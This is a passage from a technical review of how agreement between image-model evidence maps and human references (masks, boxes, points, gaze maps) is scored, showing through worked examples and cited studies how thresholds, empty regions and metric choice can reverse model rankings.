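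The Hausdorff distance is undefined when a region is empty. Reinke and colleagues describe several ways to score such images and show that they lead to different averages. The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are compared on ten images, each 224 × 224 pixels. Model A has a Hausdorff distance of 10 pixels on nine images and an empty region on the tenth, while Model B has a distance of 20 on all ten. If the empty image is skipped, Model A averages 10 and ranks first. If it is assigned the length of the image diagonal, about 317 pixels, Model A averages about 41 and Model B ranks first.

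| Convention | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the empty case | 10 | 20 | A |
| Use the image diagonal, 317 pixels | 40.7 | 20 | B |
| Rank the models on each image, with empty regions last, and average the ranks | 1.1 | 1.9 | A |

Leaving out empty cases is the riskiest option, because a model can then score better by producing no region on difficult images. Whichever option a report uses, it should give the number of empty regions separately.

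The reference can also be empty, as in a scan of a healthy patient. No agreement score is useful then, because there is no marked region to compare the model's map with. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) compared evidence maps from colonoscopy classifiers with outlines of polyps, and left out 125 frames from one collection because they had no outlined polyp. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the remaining 1,410 frames can't show what the classifiers rely on when there is no polyp.

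### How well the scores match expert judgement

Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues (2021), in *Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?*, asked 15 radiologists to rate outlines of brain tumours from one to six stars. Each radiologist rated 300 images, which showed 25 scans from three angles with four outlines. One outline was the human reference and the other three came from software. The team compared the ratings with 30 scores, including Dice, the Hausdorff distance and surface Dice.

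None of the scores correlated more than moderately with the ratings, and some less common scores correlated more strongly than Dice. Correlations were especially low for the part of the tumour that matters most in treatment. A second experiment, with eight radiologists and ultrasound images, also found low correlations.

The references may be part of the problem. The radiologists gave the human outlines an average of 4.47 stars, compared with 4.71 for the best single algorithm and 4.79 for a combination of several. An algorithm that copied the reference exactly would have had a perfect Dice score but a lower rating than either. Kofler and colleagues also note that their sample contained few poor outlines, which may have lowered the correlations.

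Very good scores may be more informative than mediocre ones. In *Qualitative Evaluation of Common Quantitative Metrics for Clinical Acceptance of Automatic Segmentation*, three radiologists judged a model's outlines of the heart on 101 CT slices. They rejected none of the 20 slices with Dice above 0.96 and none of the 25 with HD95 under 5 voxels (3D pixels). They accepted some slices with worse scores and rejected others.

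Edge-based scores are better for judging how much work an outline will need. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* cites several studies in which surface Dice tracked time saved on outlining, and whether clinicians accepted the outlines, better than volume-based scores did. This is probably because edge-based scores are more sensitive to local errors, which, as *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) points out, typically need correcting by hand. Ordinary Dice is still the most widely reported score, perhaps partly out of habit. When Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions why they had chosen their metrics, common practice was the reason in 24% of cases.

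Even a good edge score may not predict how well an outline works for treatment. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* also describes a competition on head and neck scans in which the geometric accuracy of outlines had no clear link to whether the resulting radiation doses met their targets.

These studies all concern outlines that a clinician might use or correct. Nobody has to correct the edge of an evidence map, so the advantage of edge-based scores in radiotherapy is no reason to prefer them for comparing models with people.

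### Why edges are a problem for evidence maps

Thresholded gradient maps often consist of scattered dots, and each isolated dot acts like the stray pixel in the example. The Hausdorff distance then depends on the dot farthest from the object, which helps explain why it is so sensitive to the threshold. HD95 protects against this less than its name suggests, because isolated dots make up a larger share of the predicted region's edge than of its area. The five stray pixels above are 1.2% of the area but 6.2% of the edge. Smoothing the map or deleting small specks would lower the distance, but researchers would need to report that scoring choice too.

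Class activation maps have the opposite problem. Their regions are smooth, but the exact position of the edge means little, because it depends on the threshold and on how the software fills in values between cells when it enlarges the map. For Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-rays, a Boundary IoU band of 2% of the diagonal would be 9 pixels wide, less than a third of the width of one of the map's 32-pixel cells.

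Cheng and colleagues measured how much coarseness alone lowers scores. They reduced correct object masks to a 28 × 28 grid, enlarged them again, and computed average precision, a detection score that counts masks as correct at a range of overlap cut-offs. For large objects, average precision was 95.0 with ordinary IoU and 73.0 with the boundary version. Each object had its own 28 × 28 grid, whereas the X-ray network has a 10 × 10 grid for the entire image.

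The coarseness of the maps doesn't explain every low score. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports a mean Dice of 0.248 between Grad-CAM maps and brain tumour masks, even after choosing the best threshold for each scan. It attributes the remaining mismatch mainly to the maps' low resolution. But Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the feature maps differently and normally produces maps of the same resolution, scored 0.384.

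Boundary scores can also be good when a map misses most of the region. Suppose a map marks only a 2-pixel-wide outline just inside the edge of the 20 × 20 square. Its IoU is 144 / 400 = 0.36, but its Boundary IoU is 1.00 with a 2-pixel band, and its Hausdorff distance is only 1 pixel. Cheng and colleagues recognise this weakness and recommend using the lower of IoU and Boundary IoU.

That remedy is not enough for evidence maps. A simple edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can trace many objects without a trained network. If an evidence method behaves like such a filter, its maps can match human outlines whatever the model has learned. One check is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones and recompute the maps. If the agreement score stays high, the score is not evidence that the trained model relies on the object. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco caution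 that evidence methods can respond to this randomisation in unexpected ways.

### Telling a near miss from the wrong side

Distances are still useful when regions don't overlap. Suppose a lesion 40 pixels wide lies in one lung on a 320 × 320 X-ray. One model's map marks a spot of the same size centred 50 pixels away, and another's marks a spot 160 pixels away in the other lung. Both maps have an IoU and an inside share of 0, and neither counts as a hit. But on a coarse map with 32-pixel cells, 50 pixels is less than two cells, so the low resolution may partly explain the first miss. The second spot is five cells away, which is too far for resolution to explain.

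The distance between centres shows this without requiring an edge. *Winsor-CAM* (2025), which introduces a variant of Grad-CAM, calculates the map's centre of mass, the average position of its pixels weighted by their values. It then divides the distance between that point and the centre of the human mask by the image diagonal. In the X-ray example, this gives 0.11 for the near miss and 0.35 for the wrong lung. The calculation uses the original map values, so it doesn't require a threshold either.

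The centre of mass can be misleading if a map has several bright spots. If one spot is on the lesion and an equally strong one is 160 pixels away in the other lung, the centre falls halfway between them, 80 pixels from the lesion, where the map may show no evidence. The inside share, 0.50, describes this map better. A uniform map has its centre in the middle of the image, so it gets a good score whenever the object is also there.

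For maps with several spots, measuring from the highest point to the nearest part of the reference is safer. If the hit rate is low, researchers can then divide the misses into those within one map cell of the reference, those farther away on the same side, and those on the wrong side.

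## Choosing the human reference and the threshold

An agreement score depends on how much of the evidence map counts as the model's region and on whether the human reference is a mask, a box, an outline or a point. Changing either choice can change which map scores highest, even when the model and its maps stay the same.

### From evidence map to region

A hard score needs a rule for thresholding the map. Some rules keep every pixel above a fixed fraction of the map's maximum. Others keep the top k percent of pixels, or the smallest set of pixels that holds a fixed share of the map's total. Automatic rules calculate the threshold from the map's values. Examples are the mean and Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that best splits the values into a high group and a low group.

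Suppose a map has 100 cells. One has a value of 10, four have 5, five have 4, ten have 1 and the rest have 0. The human reference consists of the ten strongest cells.

| Rule | Cells kept | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| At least half the maximum | 5 | 0.50 |
| At least 20% of the maximum | 10 | 1.00 |
| Top 20% of cells | 20 | 0.50 |
| Smallest set holding half the total | 5 | 0.50 |
| Above the mean | 20 | 0.50 |
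| More than one standard deviation above the mean | 10 | 1.00 |

The map gives every reference cell a higher value than every cell outside the reference, so it locates the reference perfectly. Four of the six rules still give it an IoU of 0.50.

The scaling of the map also affects which cells pass the threshold. Some researchers divide each map by its maximum, while others subtract the minimum first. If every value in the example were 2 higher, a threshold at half the maximum would keep 10 cells instead of 5, but subtracting the minimum first would still leave 5. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared the scaling and thresholds of six methods for locating objects. The CutMix paper described one of these two kinds of scaling, but its code used the other.

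If the human reference is a box, researchers usually turn the model's region into a box as well. They commonly draw the tightest box around the region's largest connected piece. Suppose a dog fills a box 12 cells wide and 4 high, and the thresholded map has a 4 × 4 patch on the dog's head and a 3 × 4 patch at its tail. A box around the larger patch has an IoU of 16 / 48 = 0.33, while a box around both patches has an IoU of 1.00. But a box drawn around all the pieces would also stretch to include any stray pixel. Qiu found that, on chest X-rays, the threshold and the box rule each changed results by more than most reported differences between methods.

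Many studies then apply another threshold, counting a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that boxes with IoUs of 0.499 and 0.01 both count as failures under this rule. It also cites a method that got 98.45% of boxes right on a set of bird photographs, although its IoU was only 73.12%.

### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

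Suppose two maps each have 100 cells, and the reference contains 10 of those cells. Map A's top 5 cells are all in the reference, but no others in its top 20 are. Map B has 2 reference cells in its top 5 and all 10 in its top 20.

| | Map A | Map B | Higher IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5 / (5 + 10 − 5) = 0.50 | 2 / (5 + 10 − 2) = 0.15 | A |
| Top 20% | 5 / (20 + 10 − 5) = 0.20 | 10 / (20 + 10 − 10) = 0.50 | B |

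Map A covers half the reference very precisely, and Map B covers all of it more loosely. Reporting more overlap scores at the same cut would not reveal that the maps' ranking depends on the cut. A top-k rule selects the same area from both maps, so only their overlap with the reference can differ. Precision, recall, IoU and Dice therefore always rank two maps of one image in the same order, and here all four rankings reverse together when the cut changes.

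Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found reversals of this kind on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They drew boxes from several kinds of evidence map and counted a box as wrong if its IoU was below 0.5. Each map method had its own cut, which they had tuned on separate images. The error rates, in percent, included:

| Map method | Fraction of maximum | Share of total | Multiple of mean |
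|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Excitation backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Input gradients | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |

The learned mask, the paper's own method, searches for the smallest area that lowers the network's confidence in its answer when blurred. It had the lowest error when the threshold was a fraction of the maximum. Excitation backprop, which passes a signal for the class backwards through the network, was clearly best under the other two threshold rules. With so many images, the sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so chance does not explain the reversal. Tuning the threshold did not prevent it, because the ranking also depended on the kind of rule.

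Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, varied the cut within a single rule. The study compared seven map methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using one network that separates melanomas from other lesions. At three fractions of the map's range, the mean IoUs of four methods were:

| Map method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
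| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME hides segments of the image and fits a simple model to the effect on the prediction. It ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its own score doesn't change, presumably because all the pixels in a segment share a value and the same segments stay above every threshold. LIME's lead over XRAI at 0.7 is small enough that it could be sampling error. The reversal between LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages maps from noisy copies of the image, is more convincing, because SmoothGrad leads by about 0.04 at 0.3 and LIME leads by about 0.10 at 0.7.

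Aksoy's headline claim is that the threshold can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points". That figure is how much one method's score at a single threshold differs from its score across all thresholds. That method, plain integrated gradients, came last at all three thresholds.

Aksoy, like Fong and Vedaldi, compared map methods rather than models, but the same arithmetic applies to models if one model's maps are more concentrated than another's.

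### Masks, boxes, boundaries and points

Changing the form of the reference can reverse a ranking even when the threshold has no effect. Suppose an object is a cross with arms 3 cells wide, inside a 9 × 9 box. The cross covers 45 of the box's 81 cells, including 28 on the cross's edge. An annotator marks a "point" as a 3 × 3 patch at the centre. One map covers the whole cross evenly, and another covers only the central patch.

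| Reference | Cells | IoU, whole cross | IoU, centre only | Inside share, whole cross | Inside share, centre only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 45 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Box | 81 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boundary | 28 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Point | 9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The map of the whole cross has a higher IoU than the central map on every reference except the point, where the central map's is higher. The central map scores zero on both metrics against the boundary reference, even though all its evidence is on the object.

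A box usually includes background as well as the object. In this example, 36 of the box's cells are background, and a map that marked only those cells would have an inside share of 1.00. This makes boxes a poor choice for testing whether a model relies on an object or on its immediate surroundings, particularly if the object is thin or branching. A point works for checking whether a map finds the object at all, but a map scores lower if it also covers the rest of the object.

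### Soft and hard scores

Soft scores avoid the cut by using the map's values directly. Karagoz and colleagues define a soft version of each score they study:

| Score | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Shared area / combined area | Sum of the smaller of the map and reference values at each pixel / sum of the larger |
| Hit rate | Whether the highest point is inside | Inside share after raising every map value to a power α |
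| Inside share | Precision of the thresholded region | Share of the map's total inside |
| Hausdorff distance | Largest distance between the regions, in either direction | Average distance from the reference's pixels to the map's pixels, weighted by the map's values |

For soft IoU, cells inside the reference have a value of 1 and cells outside it have a value of 0. Suppose the reference has ten cells, and a map has a value of 1 in one of them, 0.3 in the other nine and 0 everywhere else. The map's soft IoU is (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.37. Its hard IoU is 1.00 with a threshold at 20% of the maximum and 0.10 with a threshold at half the maximum. Its soft inside share is 1.00.

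Soft IoU still depends on how the map is scaled. Squaring every value would leave the order of the cells unchanged but lower soft IoU from 0.37 to 0.18. The soft hit rate depends on α. At α = 1 it equals the inside share, and as α grows it approaches the ordinary test of whether the highest point is inside.

Apart from the threshold, the soft Hausdorff distance differs from the hard version by measuring in only one direction and taking an average instead of a maximum. It can favour maps that cover less of the reference. If the reference is three cells in a row, an even map over all three has a distance of 0.89, while a map with all its value in the middle cell has a distance of 0.67. A change in ranking between soft and hard scores may therefore come from differences in what the scores measure, not only from the threshold.

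### Rankings under soft and hard scores

Karagoz and colleagues tested these choices together on four datasets:

- 1,400 synthetic images of circles, squares and triangles
- 1,400 synthetic 3D volumes containing spheres, cubes and pyramids
- BRISC2025, a set of 6,000 brain MRI slices in four classes
- MosMed, a set of 1,110 chest CT scans, of which only 50 test scans had human annotations

The team first described the spatial patterns of 15 map methods, then chose four contrasting ones for the main comparison: Grad-CAM, input gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM by a finer gradient map. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. For each object, they derived a region mask, a boundary, a box and a point from the same original mask.

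They scored every combination with five families of metric, in soft and hard form: IoU, hit rate, inside share, the share outside the reference, and Hausdorff distance. For the hard scores in the rankings, they kept the top 10% of each map. The share outside is 1 minus the inside share, so they left it out of the rankings. For each map method, they standardised and averaged the other four scores, then ranked the four references from best to worst match.

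Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Between the rankings from soft and hard scores, it averaged 0.67 on the 2D synthetic images, 0.42 on BRISC2025 and on the 3D synthetic volumes, and −0.17 on MosMed. The best-matching reference changed for 25% of the map methods on the 2D synthetic images and on BRISC2025, 50% on the 3D synthetic volumes, and 75% on MosMed.

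These figures rank references within a method, so they do not measure how often one method overtakes another. They are also coarse, because four items form only six pairs and each pair that changes order lowers tau by a third. On MosMed, tau for the four methods was 0, −1, −0.33 and 0.67. A change for "25% of methods" means one method out of four, and on BRISC2025 that change comes from the difference between average scores of 1.212 and 1.206.

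For each reference and metric, the standardised scores of the four map methods add up to zero. A method's "best-matching" reference is therefore the one on which it scores highest relative to the other three, which may not be the one it overlaps most.

Readers are more likely to care about which method comes first on a given reference. The appendix to the study makes it possible to work this out. With the region mask, the average standardised scores change as follows from soft to hard:

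| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D synthetic | 0.13 → 0.22 | 0.02 → −0.10 | **0.88 → 0.78** | −1.03 → −0.90 |
| BRISC2025 | 0.14 → **1.21** | **1.23** → 0.29 | −0.83 → −0.86 | −0.54 → −0.64 |
| 3D synthetic | 0.30 → **0.92** | −0.58 → 0.40 | **1.01** → −0.56 | −0.73 → −0.76 |
| MosMed | −0.84 → −0.37 | −0.69 → −0.26 | 0.46 → −0.40 | **1.07 → 1.03** |

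The top-ranked method, in bold, changes from Guided Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM on BRISC2025 and from integrated gradients to Grad-CAM on the 3D synthetic set. It stays the same on the other two datasets. The top-ranked method changes in nine of the 16 combinations of dataset and reference, including all four on BRISC2025.

Changing the reference matters less in these data. When a boundary, box or point replaces the region mask and the form of the score stays the same, the leader changes in 6 of 24 cases. But all four references came from the same mask, so this comparison probably understates the effect of switching between more different references, such as a mask and a gaze map.

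The BRISC2025 reversal is probably larger than sampling error. With 1,000 test images, Guided Grad-CAM leads by 1.09 on soft scores and trails by 0.92 on hard ones. When the team resampled the images, its reported 95% intervals for soft averages on this dataset were less than 0.25 wide, but it did not report the same check for hard scores. The averages also hide disagreement between metrics. Grad-CAM did well on soft IoU with the region mask (1.00), but its inside share and soft hit rate pulled its average down to 0.14.

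Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the metric and reference to the shape of the maps, such as using overlap scores and region masks for smooth patches. This may help when describing map methods. But when testing whether a model uses the same evidence as people, the claim under test should determine the reference, because choosing one that resembles the map can raise the score without any change in the model.

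### How earlier progress in localisation disappeared

Research on weakly supervised localisation had a similar problem several years earlier. In this task, a network learns only from image labels such as "duck", and researchers then use its evidence map to locate the object. Class activation maps tend to pick out only the object's most distinctive part, so later methods tried to spread the evidence over the whole object, often by hiding parts of the image or of the network's features during training.

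Published scores rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. A prediction counted as correct only if it had the right class and a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Most of the methods cut their maps at or near 20% of the maximum. At a fixed cut, a more diffuse map gives a larger region, which can improve the box even if the map is no better at separating the object from the background.

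Choe and colleagues re-tested CAM and five later methods with three network designs. They gave each method 30 random settings, chose the best on the same separate set of labelled images, and used scores that did not depend on a fixed cut. They also scored location alone, without requiring the right class. The table gives CAM's average score and the later methods' differences from it, in percentage points:

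| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

No method improved on CAM by more than 0.2 points on average. Choe and colleagues point to the threshold as one reason earlier papers reported larger gains, along with differences in training and in how many labelled images earlier teams had used to choose their settings. For example, ADL's score for naming and locating birds with one network fell from a published 52.4% to 39.2%, which they attribute to shorter training. The published gains did not hold up in a controlled comparison, but the re-test does not show how much of each gain came from the threshold.

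Some maps cannot match the object's outline at any threshold. Photographs of ducks often show water and seldom show feet. If a patch of water is better evidence for "duck" than a patch of feet, an accurate map of the evidence gives water the higher value, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. The mismatch with the duck's outline would then be real, and would reflect what the network learned from the labels.

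### Remedies and their costs

A threshold sweep computes the score at many thresholds and plots the results. If one model's curve is higher throughout the reasonable range, its lead does not depend on the threshold. If the curves cross, researchers can report where. Aksoy used 19 thresholds, which takes 19 times as many score calculations as a single threshold, but the maps need computing only once.

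The range of thresholds needs a justification. Karagoz and colleagues varied the threshold from the top 1% of pixels to the whole image, and called a score stable once it stayed close to its final value. With region masks on the 2D synthetic images, IoU became stable only when the region contained 75% of the pixels for integrated gradients and 90% for Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. It never became stable for input gradients. Every map has the same IoU at 100%, so stability near that end doesn't help in choosing between maps.

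Threshold-free scores reduce the sweep to one number, but they differ in how they do it:

- The area under the IoU curve, which Aksoy proposes, adds up IoU over all the cuts. Averaging can hide a reversal. In the earlier example, Map A's average over the two cuts is 0.35 and Map B's is 0.33, which looks like a near tie.
- Best-cut accuracy, which Choe and colleagues call MaxBoxAcc, uses whichever cut gives the most correct boxes over the whole dataset. If each map in the example could use the better of its two cuts, both would score 0.50.
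- Pixel average precision uses the order of the pixels. At each cut, it multiplies precision by the increase in recall, then adds up the results. If a 2-cell reference occupies first and fourth place in the map's order, the score is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Aksoy's score also depends on the range of thresholds used. They run from 0.05 to 0.95, a range of 0.9, so a map with the same IoU at every threshold scores 0.9 times that IoU. This accounts for the 10% gap that Aksoy reports between LIME's single-threshold and threshold-free scores. Object size still affects the score too. Blur integrated gradients scored 0.096 on both small and large lesions, while Grad-CAM scored 0.046 on small lesions and 0.171 on large ones, so which method scores higher depends on the lesion sizes in the sample.

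A different drawback of best-cut scores is that they use the human references to choose the cut. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that doing this on the test set breaks the rule that the task uses only image labels. The paper moved its comparison to separate photographs but still used best-cut scores there. When comparing models with people, giving every model its best cut can be a fair way to rank the models. It is less suitable for a claim about one model's level of agreement, since the score is the highest that any cut could produce.

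These scores still depend on other choices. Choe and colleagues' first version of best-cut accuracy used only the largest connected piece and an IoU requirement of 0.5. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) also describes the revised version, which considers boxes around all the pieces and averages over requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With this version, and with networks taken from the end of training instead of their best point, all five later methods averaged below CAM. Hide-and-Seek went from 0.2 points above CAM to 1.0 below.

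The remaining option is to fix the threshold on separate data. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does this for text. It takes the average number of words people marked in the training examples and keeps that many of the model's top words in each test example (3, 15 and 9 for its three datasets). The rule is easy to state in advance, but it ignores variation between examples. If a person marked one word and the rule keeps three, IoU cannot exceed 0.33.

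Separate data for choosing the threshold takes work to prepare. Choe and colleagues collected and annotated 1,000 extra bird photographs and drew 18,532 boxes on a second set of ImageNet pictures. Choosing the threshold on the test images takes less work, but the reported agreement will tend to be too high if the same images supply both the threshold and the final score. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) kept only values above the 99th percentile for brain scans and the 95th for natural images, because those thresholds gave the highest scores in nearly all cases.

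Researchers must also decide whether to use the same threshold for all models. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) applied the same threshold to its own maps and to Grad-CAM's "for fairness". But a shared threshold is not neutral if one method's values are more concentrated, so Choe and colleagues used a separate threshold for each method. Choosing the threshold on separate data can stop researchers from picking the one that favours their preferred model, but a single threshold can still favour concentrated maps over diffuse ones, or the reverse. Researchers who rank models at a fixed threshold therefore still need to report results across a range of thresholds.

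## Scores that compare whole heat maps

A gaze map fades gradually from the places where people looked most to the places they ignored, so turning it into a region requires a second threshold in addition to the one for the evidence map. Researchers who compare models with gaze therefore usually choose scores that work on whole maps. Most of these scores come from research on saliency models, which predict where people will look in an image.

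An eye tracker records fixations, the points where the eye pauses. Blurring the fixations gives a continuous human map. In the formulas below, P is the model's map and Q is the human map, each divided by its total so that its values add up to 1. z(P) is the model's map in standard units, with the map's mean subtracted from every value and the result divided by the standard deviation.

| Score | Formula | Scale |
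|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | average of z(P) × z(Q) over all pixels | −1 to 1, best at 1 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Pearson correlation of the pixels' ranks | −1 to 1, best at 1 |
| Histogram intersection (SIM) | sum over pixels of the smaller of P and Q | 0 to 1, best at 1 |
| KL divergence | sum over pixels of Q × ln(Q / P) | best at 0, no upper limit |
| Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) | average of z(P) at the fixations | 0 is chance, higher is better |
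| AUC-Judd | probability that P is higher at a random fixated pixel than at a random other pixel, with ties counting half | 0.5 is chance, best at 1 |

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". Lowering a threshold on the map's values increases the fraction of fixations above it, but also the fraction of other pixels above it. Plotting the first fraction against the second gives a curve, and the area under it equals the probability in the table.

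NSS and AUC-Judd normally use the recorded fixations, but some studies reconstruct them from the blurred human map. *There is More to Attention* (2025) thresholds the map to get fixation points for NSS. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, treat the top 5% of pixels as fixated. Both methods reintroduce a threshold, which a report should state.

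### Six scores on a ten-cell map

Suppose an image is a row of ten cells and people looked at cells 3 and 7. The human map has a value of 0.34 in each of those two cells and 0.04 in the other eight. For NSS and AUC-Judd, there is one fixation in cell 3 and one in cell 7. Six possible model maps get these scores:

| Model's map | Pearson | Spearman | SIM | KL | NSS | AUC-Judd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
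| Exact copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Flattened: 0.14 in cells 3 and 7, 0.09 elsewhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Uneven: 0.54 in cell 3, 0.14 in cell 7, 0.04 elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Missed region: 0.64 in cell 3, 0.04 elsewhere | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: 0.24 in cells 3, 7 and 10, 0.04 elsewhere | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.53 | 0.94 |
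| Small displacement: 0.34 in cells 3 and 8, 0.04 elsewhere | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The map with the missed region has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.18. In standard units, its value is 3.00 in cell 3 and −0.33 in cell 7, which gives an NSS of 1.33. Its SIM is 0.70, the sum of 0.34 for cell 3 and 0.04 for each of the other nine cells.

KL divergence is most sensitive to missed regions, because it divides by the model's value. If the missed cell had a value of 0 instead of 0.04, with the difference added to cell 3, KL would be infinite. Software avoids this by adding a small constant to the map, but the constant then largely determines the score. KL would be 2.5 with a constant of 0.0001, and 11.7 with the constant of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ used by the MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public ranking of saliency models. This is a practical problem for Grad-CAM, which sets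 all negative totals to zero.

The same small change would lower the Spearman correlation from 0.67 to 0 and AUC-Judd from 0.75 to 0.50, because cell 7 would drop from a tie with the background to last place. The Pearson correlation would fall only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

AUC-Judd penalizes false alarms the least of the scores here. If the extra peak in cell 10 were even slightly lower than the two correct peaks, AUC-Judd would be 1.00. The extra peak lowers NSS by raising the map's mean and standard deviation, and it lowers the Pearson correlation in the same way. KL has no separate penalty for false alarms and rises only because the extra peak takes value away from the correct cells.

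SIM's formula is symmetric in the two maps, but a false alarm lowers the score less than a missed region of the same size. Deleting a region that holds half the human map's total lowers SIM from 1 to 0.50. Adding a region of that size where nobody looked lowers it only to 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, because dividing by the new total shrinks the false alarm along with everything else.

**Small displacements.** None of the six scores measures distance. Moving the second peak from cell 7 to its neighbour counts as a missed region plus a false alarm, and moving it to cell 10 would give the same scores. Only blurring makes a near miss score better than a distant one.

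### Changes that leave a score the same

Each score ignores certain changes to the model's map:

| Change to every value in the map | Spearman, AUC-Judd | Pearson, NSS | SIM, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 3 | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Add a constant | no effect | no effect | score changes |
| Square | no effect | score changes | score changes |

Spearman and AUC-Judd depend only on the order of the values, and Pearson and NSS do not change when the values are rescaled or shifted by a constant. The flattened map therefore gets a perfect score on all four, even though its peaks are only about 1.6 times as high as the background, compared with 8.5 times in the human map. Of the six scores, only SIM and KL separate the flattened map from the exact copy.

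Scores that are unaffected by the same change to a heat map can agree without providing independent evidence. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) compares transformers with gaze on Pearson, NSS, AUC-Judd, KL and SIM, and describes the five as complementary. However, Pearson, NSS and AUC-Judd would not detect that a map is nearly flat. Pearson and NSS are especially similar because they differ only by a factor that depends on the human data. In the worked example, NSS is exactly twice the Pearson correlation in every row. If the human map is blurred, the two scores are less tightly linked but still related. This overlap matters for the captioning models discussed later, whose attention is almost flat.

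Preprocessing can remove the contrast before SIM or KL is computed. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) set negative values to zero, subtract each map's minimum, divide by the range and then divide by the total. In the worked example, these steps would turn both the human map and the flattened map into 0.5 in cells 3 and 7 and 0 elsewhere, raising SIM from 0.60 to 1.00.

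The same study shows how far apart two kinds of score can be. Stefani and colleagues compared several networks with the gaze of one radiologist on 107 test X-rays. Along with Pearson, they used Jensen–Shannon similarity, a relative of KL that measures how far each map is from the average of the two and has a maximum of 1. Four of their six results were:

| Network | Map method | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Pearson |
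|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Score-CAM | 0.737 | 0.352 |
| Transformer, all layers trained | Relevance propagation | 0.482 | 0.162 |
| Transformer, most layers frozen | Relevance propagation | 0.653 | −0.043 |
| Vision Mamba | Relevance propagation | 0.821 | −0.011 |

Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. Relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network. Vision Mamba is a newer design that processes an image's patches as a sequence.

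Stefani and colleagues conclude that freezing most of the transformer's layers brought its maps closer to the radiologist's gaze. The Jensen–Shannon scores support this, but the Pearson correlations show the maps moving further from the gaze. The Pearson difference is about 0.20, which with 107 images is more than ten times its standard error and too large to be sampling noise.

They also conclude that the Vision Mamba map highlights the right region and differs from the radiologist's only in how strongly it marks each part, but these two scores are not enough to show that. In the ten-cell example, a uniform map has a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.82 to the human map, although it has no information about where people looked. Adding a little random noise to it would give a Pearson correlation of zero on average. An uninformative map could therefore also produce high overlap with no correlation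 if the radiologist's gaze was spread widely.

### Why eight scores ranked gaze models differently

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, investigated why the MIT Saliency Benchmark's rankings depended so much on the score. They analysed eight scores, including all those above except Spearman. The other three were:

- Earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other, counting both the amount moved and how far
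- Information gain, which measures how much better a map predicts the fixations than a baseline map does
- Shuffled AUC, a version of AUC that corrects for people's tendency to look near the centre

The benchmark has 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds. Bylinskii and colleagues scored simple maps whose quality was already known. In one test, they scored the human map after setting a random quarter of its above-average pixels to zero.

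| Map | Pearson | NSS | AUC-Judd | SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
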